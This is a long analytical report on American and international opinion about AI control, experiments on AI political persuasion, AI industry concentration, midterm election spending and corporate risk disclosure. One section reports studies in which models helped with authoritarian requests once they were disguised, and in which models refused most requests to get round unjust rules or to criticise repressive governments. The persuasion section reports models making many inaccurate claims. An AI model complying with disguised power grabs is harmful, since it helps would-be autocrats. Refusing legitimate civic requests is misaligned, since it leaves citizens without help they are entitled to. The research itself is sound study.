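Concern about AI is widespread in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey of 1,202 adults, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

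The best evidence that the public wants control over AI is another Quinnipiac result. Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards by 86% to 9%, even if this slows development. A requirement would go further than the voluntary accord with AI companies that President Trump had announced the day before the results came out. But the question didn't specify who would write the standards or whether anyone could block a model that failed them, so supporters of a European-style regulator, a Californian disclosure law or private auditors could all have said yes.

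In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This result is harder to interpret, because most people presumably took the question to be about machines, not about whether the executives in charge of them answer to the public.

Small differences in the options offered can change poll results a lot. An autumn Wall Street Journal poll found 57% support for immediate federal regulation and 63% for a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, but another 47% wanted them to slow down. Some who chose slowing down would probably have agreed to a pause if that had been the only alternative to carrying on.

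### Whom people trust to exercise control

Americans who want more control over AI have little confidence in the people who might exercise it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Labow reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough.

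These answers can be consistent, because people can distrust the current government for regulating too little and still want it to regulate. But the distrust matters for the design of a law, since a licensing system that gave officials wide discretion would give power to people whom much of the public distrusts. An independent body that had to publish the reasons for its decisions would fit public opinion better, though no poll described here included that option.

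Trust in governments to regulate AI varies greatly between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, and in the median country 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. In the median country, 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. People outside the United States use models from American companies but cannot vote for the officials who oversee them, so American regulation can protect these users without giving them any control over it.

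### What people would give up

Almost everyone favours safety when it doesn't require giving anything up, so the most informative questions include a trade-off. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg article on the Quinnipiac survey, reports that 81% thought safety should come before innovation. But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and according to the article, it is unclear how people would rank safety against staying ahead.

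AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several aims separately, which gives a rough ranking. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that human control and protecting workers came first, with about eight in ten people calling each extremely or very important. Most people said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Politicians who defend light regulation mainly as a way to beat China are therefore appealing to the lowest-rated of these aims. But people could rate every aim as very important, so they didn't have to choose between them.

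For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, made 1,007 likely voters choose between policy options in June. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and the option of no regulation always lost. In earlier polling by the institute, reported by TIME, large majorities were sceptical that America should race to build more powerful AI, unconstrained by regulation, to compete with China. These results are consistent with those of other pollsters, but the institute chose which alternatives to offer and presents its findings as an argument for regulation.

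The order of questions can also influence the answers. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey for the American advocacy group Demand Progress, 76% of adults said companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. The question listed just before this one asked whether AI could be dangerous, for instance by developing biological or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users, so respondents would have had those dangers in mind when they answered.

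In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults, presenting the argument that regulation may harm innovation before asking for their final views. Respondents were receptive to this argument, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, said that the public is wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. The survey is better evidence of considered preferences than polls that find larger majorities but present no counter-argument.

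Gallup likewise found in 2025 that Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Trust in AI seems to explain part of the disagreement. Among people who favoured keeping the rules, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. Support for regulation could fall if better products make people trust AI more, or rise after a serious accident.

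None of these surveys measures how much people would give up for public control. Someone who would accept a six-month delay but not a two-year one gives the same answer to "even if it slows development" as someone who would accept any delay. A conjoint study could distinguish them by having people choose repeatedly between two packages of policies that differ in several ways at once. One package might combine an independent regulator with slower growth and a smaller lead over China, while the other might leave decisions to companies and bring faster growth. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much growth people would give up for a regulator, or whether they care who controls AI once they know that it is safe. The second estimate matters most for ranking public control as an aim in its own right, because pollsters have so far mostly treated outside control as a means to safety.

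### Whether AI decides votes

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the midterm elections, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. These voters would not necessarily vote on that issue, since someone can prefer such a candidate and still choose the opponent because of the cost of living.

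Suppose 710 of 1,000 voters want stricter guardrails, but only 30 of them would switch parties to get them. If 25 opponents would switch to prevent them, a candidate who supports stricter guardrails gains a net five votes. An industry that spends heavily against the candidate could easily cancel out that gain. The outcome depends less on the size of the majority than on how strongly each side feels, which a simple question about preferences does not measure.

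Opinions on AI seem less settled than opinions on older issues. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans, but 16% gave no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six. This suggests that many voters had not yet connected AI with their usual party loyalties. The question was about the parties' competence, so it does not measure how important voters thought AI was.

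Voters also seem to make limited use of AI when deciding how to vote. According to Labow, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. These figures are too low to support the claim that citizens already depend on AI to understand politics, though 10% could be enough to affect a close election if the AI's answers were slanted.

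Claims Journal reports that AI did become a key issue in the midterms, and that many candidates in both parties campaigned against its expansion. But it attributes this to fears of job losses and to the effects of data centres on local communities, including higher electricity prices. AI Now's strategy of campaigning on data centres and wages fits this evidence. Voters who oppose a data centre may also want independent testing of frontier models, but a politician can address their objection to the data centre without doing anything about testing.

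## Experiments on crowding out and on AI persuasion

People who campaign for public control over AI compete for attention with people who warn about bioweapons, rogue AI and lost jobs. If people could only worry a fixed amount about AI, each campaign would weaken the others. Experiments can test this by showing people one kind of warning and asking how much they worry about another danger. They can also test part of the argument from epistemic dependence, namely whether those who control an AI system could use it to change users' political opinions.

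### Do warnings about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

AlgorithmWatch's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from present problems is partly a claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, while those in the second were half American and half British.

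Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts on one topic: AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms (such as bias), or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

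The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
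| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, if anything, immediate harms too. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment looks like crowding out, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. But the designs differed slightly, with participants rating one statement of each kind in the second experiment and all of them in the third. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that these mixed results give no consistent evidence of distraction.

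Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. They thought immediate harms were more likely, and expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened.

Participants read only five headlines, and the experiments did not measure the effect of reading such headlines every week for a year. None of the groups read about power concentration. The results make it somewhat less likely that a campaign about the power of AI executives would reduce concern about bioweapons, but the experiments did not test this.

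### Attention and money outside the experiments

A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on bioweapons cannot spend it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

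The spring of 2023 offers a rough test of crowding out, because warnings about extinction became front-page news after the release of GPT-4. If they took attention from present harms, the loss should have been visible soon afterwards, but mostly it wasn't. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models.

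Discussion of existential risk crowded out some discussion of other subjects at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers defended this by saying that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms.

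The release of ChatGPT a few months earlier weakens all of this evidence, because it increased interest in everything to do with AI and could have hidden a loss. It also weakens the opposite claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It points out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment may have led to the talk.

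Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks that people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms have often helped each other in policy since Biden's executive order, even though they have been unwilling to work together. That is plausible for broad executive orders, which can cover another concern by adding a section. It is less plausible for a bill that also overrides state AI laws, like the Senate draft of September 2026. Such a bill could remove protections against present harms even if voters' worries did not change.

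### How far a conversation moves political opinion

In December 2025, Science and Nature published large experiments on AI persuasion on the same day. The Science paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1.

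Post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves, affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did. This limits the advantage of the richest developers. Ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. With its help, a small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, added less than half a point.

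This could concentrate power or spread it. A developer could make its model more persuasive through training that outsiders do not see, but so could a group with an open-weight model and a modest budget.

The Nature paper, by Lin and colleagues, tested persuasion about real candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger on people who had opposed that candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, perhaps because people had firmer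 opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. That figure comes from other studies with other participants, so a comparison within one experiment is more reliable. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made such a comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned people to a conversation with one of four models, a campaign video, or an unrelated video. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The conversations raised support by 20 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, so people in the AI groups spent longer on the subject.

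AI is also more persuasive than humans given the same opportunity to talk. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a test of persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

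### How long the effect lasts, and whether people act on it

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the Science paper, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in Lin's experiment about a third did. Five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

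People can also change their opinions without changing their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. Arguing from facts changed opinions the most but produced the fewest extra signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

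This matters for elections because campaigns spend much of their effort getting supporters to vote. But signing an online petition takes a minute while voting can take an afternoon, so results for petitions may not apply to voting.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The models in the Science paper persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce more false ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue from information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

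The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the Science and Nature papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chen and colleagues also found that arguing from information does not help every model, and that it made OpenAI's models considerably less persuasive.

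The debaters experiment offers the best evidence about how AI persuades. AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Listeners were a poor safeguard against false claims, because whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

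A rule requiring accuracy would protect voters from misinformation but might not make AI much less persuasive. Labels might not help either, since earlier research cited in the same paper found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their impact. Vargiu and Nai also want transparency about what developers optimise for in post-training. That looks more useful, because developers could deliberately make a model more persuasive at that stage.

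### From a paid conversation to an election

Participants in these experiments were paid, but a campaign has to find voters who will spend several minutes discussing politics with its chatbot without pay.

Suppose a state has a million voters and a campaign gets 5% of them to talk to its chatbot. If a 3-point effect means that 3 in every 100 of them switch sides, which is a generous assumption, the campaign gains 1,500 supporters. If a third of the effect remains a month later, it keeps 500 of them. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. A rival campaign with its own chatbot could cancel out that change.

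*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but does not let it buy an election. Newer models are more persuasive, which should lower the cost, but they do not make voters easier to reach.

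The calculation is different for a company whose assistant people already use, because it does not have to find an audience. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 10% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to help decide whom to vote for. If one slanted assistant advised 10% of a million voters, the margin would change by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, under the same assumptions. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about the same percentage margin. The 2026 debaters paper likewise warns that even if every campaign has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

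That scenario assumes more than the experiments have shown. The 10% do not all use the same assistant, and some may use one only to look up a candidate's record. According to Nature Asia, Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People might be easier to influence if they did not know, but outsiders could discover a slant strong enough to matter through a leak or by comparing assistants. However, a person may consult an assistant hundreds of times a year, and the effect of a single conversation is weak evidence of the combined effect of small nudges.

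The evidence supports concern about very close elections and obscure ballot measures more than concern that a company could choose a president at will. It also supports outside audits even if AI does not become much more capable, because today's models are already persuasive enough that auditors should check them for a hidden slant.

### Whether models refuse to help people take power

One safeguard against AI-enabled coups is to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this safeguard, because trying to change someone's vote is legal. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the models agreed to try in every conversation.

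In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested whether AI models would comply with authoritarian requests. Some models refused when he asked directly, but all of them complied when he disguised the request. If that result holds generally, refusals might stop an official acting on impulse but not a serious plotter, who would presumably take the time to disguise the request.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals across a wider range of requests. The researchers asked 24 models, half American and half Chinese, for help with goals such as winning a licence that a competitor held. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. Refusals of this last kind rose from 13.8% when the other party was an individual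 to 41.3% when it was a society.

Models are more cautious when more people would lose power, which is encouraging. But the requests mentioned no illegal means, so the figures do not show how often models would help with a coup. More caution is also not always better, because the study's definition of taking power from someone includes an opposition candidate who wants to unseat a president. To protect democracy, models would need to distinguish that candidate from a president who wants to cancel the election. The models were only slightly more likely to refuse users who were already powerful, and the difference was not detectable within any single kind of request.

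Refusals can even protect those in power. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule, but they generally still declined to help. Together with Hall's result, this suggests that a would-be dictator could trick a model into helping him, and that the same model might then refuse to help citizens get round his decrees.

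Some models are also reluctant to help people criticise repressive governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The models were more than twice as likely to refuse a request for political criticism when its target was a repressive government, as measured by Freedom House. The Board used an Australian internet address and services hosted mainly in the United States, so people can encounter these refusals even if they don't live under a repressive government.

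Where a developer is based explains some of the pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country concerned. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused requests to help people organise more often than requests that merely expressed an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles the Chinese state's censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. The experiment cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese models also differ in their training data and design. But the gap appeared in open-weight models too, so people who download them in a democracy may encounter some of the same restrictions.

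## Data on concentration, political money and disclosure

A handful of developers decide what the leading AI assistants will argue for and what they will refuse. The industry's concentration depends on whether one measures chips, the computing power that companies build from them, models, or the businesses that pay to use the models. One company makes almost all the leading chips, while several compete closely in frontier models.

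### Chips and computing power

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Among the companies that design the chips, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. Stead and Hobbs give a higher figure for Nvidia, 83%, because they measure its share of the market's value in a single quarter, while the 60% figure covers computing power built up over several years.

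Drawing on company disclosures and analysts, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so it understates what Chinese companies can use.

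The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using in December 2025, measured in H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
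|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the total is about 20 million, and the five developers were using roughly 30% of it. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and older products, such as the systems that choose adverts and posts for Google's and Meta's users. Epoch AI notes that the developers' share may become much larger within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

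No single developer had most of the computing power, and the top two were too close to rank. But some of these rivals depend on each other. Google competes with Anthropic and also rents it chips, which gives Google potential leverage over Anthropic that market shares would not show.

Newcomers would find it very expensive to join the owners. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the largest cloud and internet companies made $156.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026 and will spend $770 billion over the year if the current trend continues. Private investment in AI is also very uneven between countries, at $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, according to AI Index figures reported by Quartz. The gap in total funding is smaller, since Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000.

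### Frontier models

Companies produced 87 (92%) of the 95 notable models that the AI Index counted for 2025. Universities produced one on their own. A government that wants independent advice on frontier models can therefore consult few people who have built one outside a company.

Epoch AI's count of models is a poor measure of concentration within the industry. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total, and more than a dozen other organisations released the rest. The count is based on a list curated by hand by Epoch AI's staff rather than a complete census, and it gives a minor model the same weight as the best in the world.

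The leading AI models are close in measured performance. Quartz reports that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, and that the margin had shifted back and forth since early 2025. Epoch AI compares the four-month lag of the best open-weight models to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This is the best evidence against the view that one company already has a decisive lead, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. A developer that kept its strongest system for internal use could be further ahead than it appears in public rankings, which is what worries people who write about AI-enabled coups.

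### Business use and the concentration index

The most recent shares of business spending come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on companies' use of AI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which comes out on top. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through an API (a connection that lets a company's own software call the model). OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these three is:

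55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The other suppliers have 5% between them, which could add at most 25 points. A year earlier the three shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which gives 2,770. The market therefore became much more concentrated in one year.

American competition authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines had set that level at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the second Trump administration has kept the stricter version (Global Legal Post). This market is highly concentrated by either standard. If OpenAI bought Google's API business, the index would rise by 558 points (2 × 31 × 9), so the authorities would presume the deal illegal. The presumption applies only to mergers, however, and Anthropic raised the index mostly by winning customers, which is legal.

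The result also depends on how the market is defined. Open-weight models account for 4% of API spending in Menlo's data but 19% of usage, because they are cheap. An index based on usage would presumably be lower.

Another investor, the venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, ranks the companies differently. Its survey put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The survey appears to be several months older than Menlo's report and covers a different sample, so both could be right. The disagreement matters less for concentration than for which company ranks first, since a company with 56% contributes 3,136 points to the index by itself.

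Payment records are a useful check because they don't rely on what customers say. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analysed spending by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card provider. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for some kind of AI. For these figures to be consistent, at least 28.6% of the businesses must have paid both companies, which is at least half of those that paid for AI. Many customers therefore already have a second supplier and could move work to it if the first raised its prices.

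The average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, fell by 21% in a month, though some of that drop may be due to customers switching to cheaper models. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in the same month, and Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on the two leaders.

The market is competitive for customers despite its high concentration index, but price competition gives the public only a limited kind of control. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of these are venture-backed technology and finance companies. If the developers listen to their customers, they will mostly be listening to these companies.

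### Political money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies try to influence the law by lobbying officials and spending on elections. Federal lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but give only one total for all of them, so they don't show how much Meta or Google spends lobbying on AI rather than tax or privacy. The totals are easier to interpret for specialist AI developers. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000.

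Spending on the 2026 elections was far larger. It went mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to a count by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent most of the money before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

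Two networks with opposing positions on AI regulation each fund candidates in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

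Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for a New York City seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" in the race.

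Estimates of AI political spending depend on what they include. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put pro-AI spending at just over $29 million shortly before the election, with $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. That figure excludes spending by groups that seek stricter rules and by "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. The true total is therefore higher than any count based on public filings.

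The industry could also afford to spend much more. In early 2026, the big cloud and internet companies were spending $79 million on data centres and equipment about every 66 minutes.

Anthropic pays to elect supporters of AI safety rules, whereas the industry is usually pictured as spending money to avoid regulation. People who mainly fear catastrophic misuse may be glad of this, but those who put public control first have reason to worry about both networks, because in both, people who own or run AI companies are helping to choose the legislators who will regulate them.

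### Why results do not show the effect of the money

Judging an industry's election adverts by whether the candidate wins can be misleading. A candidate who would get 45% of the vote without help still loses, with 48%, if the adverts add three points, while one who would get 56% without help wins even if the adverts add nothing.

The cryptocurrency industry pioneered this style of spending. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Much of Fairshake's record came from giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway.

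Losses can mislead too, because groups tend to spend most on candidates who are in trouble. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by AI networks lost, regardless of which network supported them. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better, so a general swing against Republicans explains at least part of the losses.

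To measure the effect of AI-related election spending in 2026, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without the money. They could estimate this if a group chose at random where in a state to show its adverts, by comparing the areas that saw them with similar areas that did not. No such study of the 2026 spending has come out.

Even that would miss the effect on politicians who were never targets. In July, Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by figures from OpenAI and a16z aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state AI rules. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill, and no campaign filing would record it. The South Carolina result could instead embolden her. White thinks that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that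 the November results weakened it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What companies disclose

AI developers have been publishing less about their models, which makes it harder for the public to judge their decisions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary on the AI Index. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

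Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at disclosure by a much wider group of companies. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from each company. A language model searched the documents for any acknowledgement of the 24 AI risks from the team's Delphi study of experts, and people checked every classification. A statement counted as an acknowledgement if it recognised that a risk existed or was relevant,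 even if the company did not say what it was doing about it.

Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risks, compared with an estimated 62% of the top 1,000. The table shows some of the results by risk.

| Risk | Top 100 companies | Estimate for top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% |
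| Governance failure | 7% | 2.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Misaligned AI | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% |

None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralization, which nearly a quarter of the experts in the Delphi study had chosen as a top concern. Because these companies are a sample, the true share among the top 1,000 could be as high as 2.7%. Across all 24 risks, companies were no more likely to acknowledge the ones that experts considered most severe (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

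The most likely explanation for the zero is that companies write annual reports for investors and warn them about things that could cost the company money. Discrimination leads to lawsuits and cyberattacks shut down factories, but a company that gains power from AI will usually become more profitable. Banks and manufacturers would have more reason to raise the subject, since they could come to depend on a few AI suppliers, but none did so in these terms.

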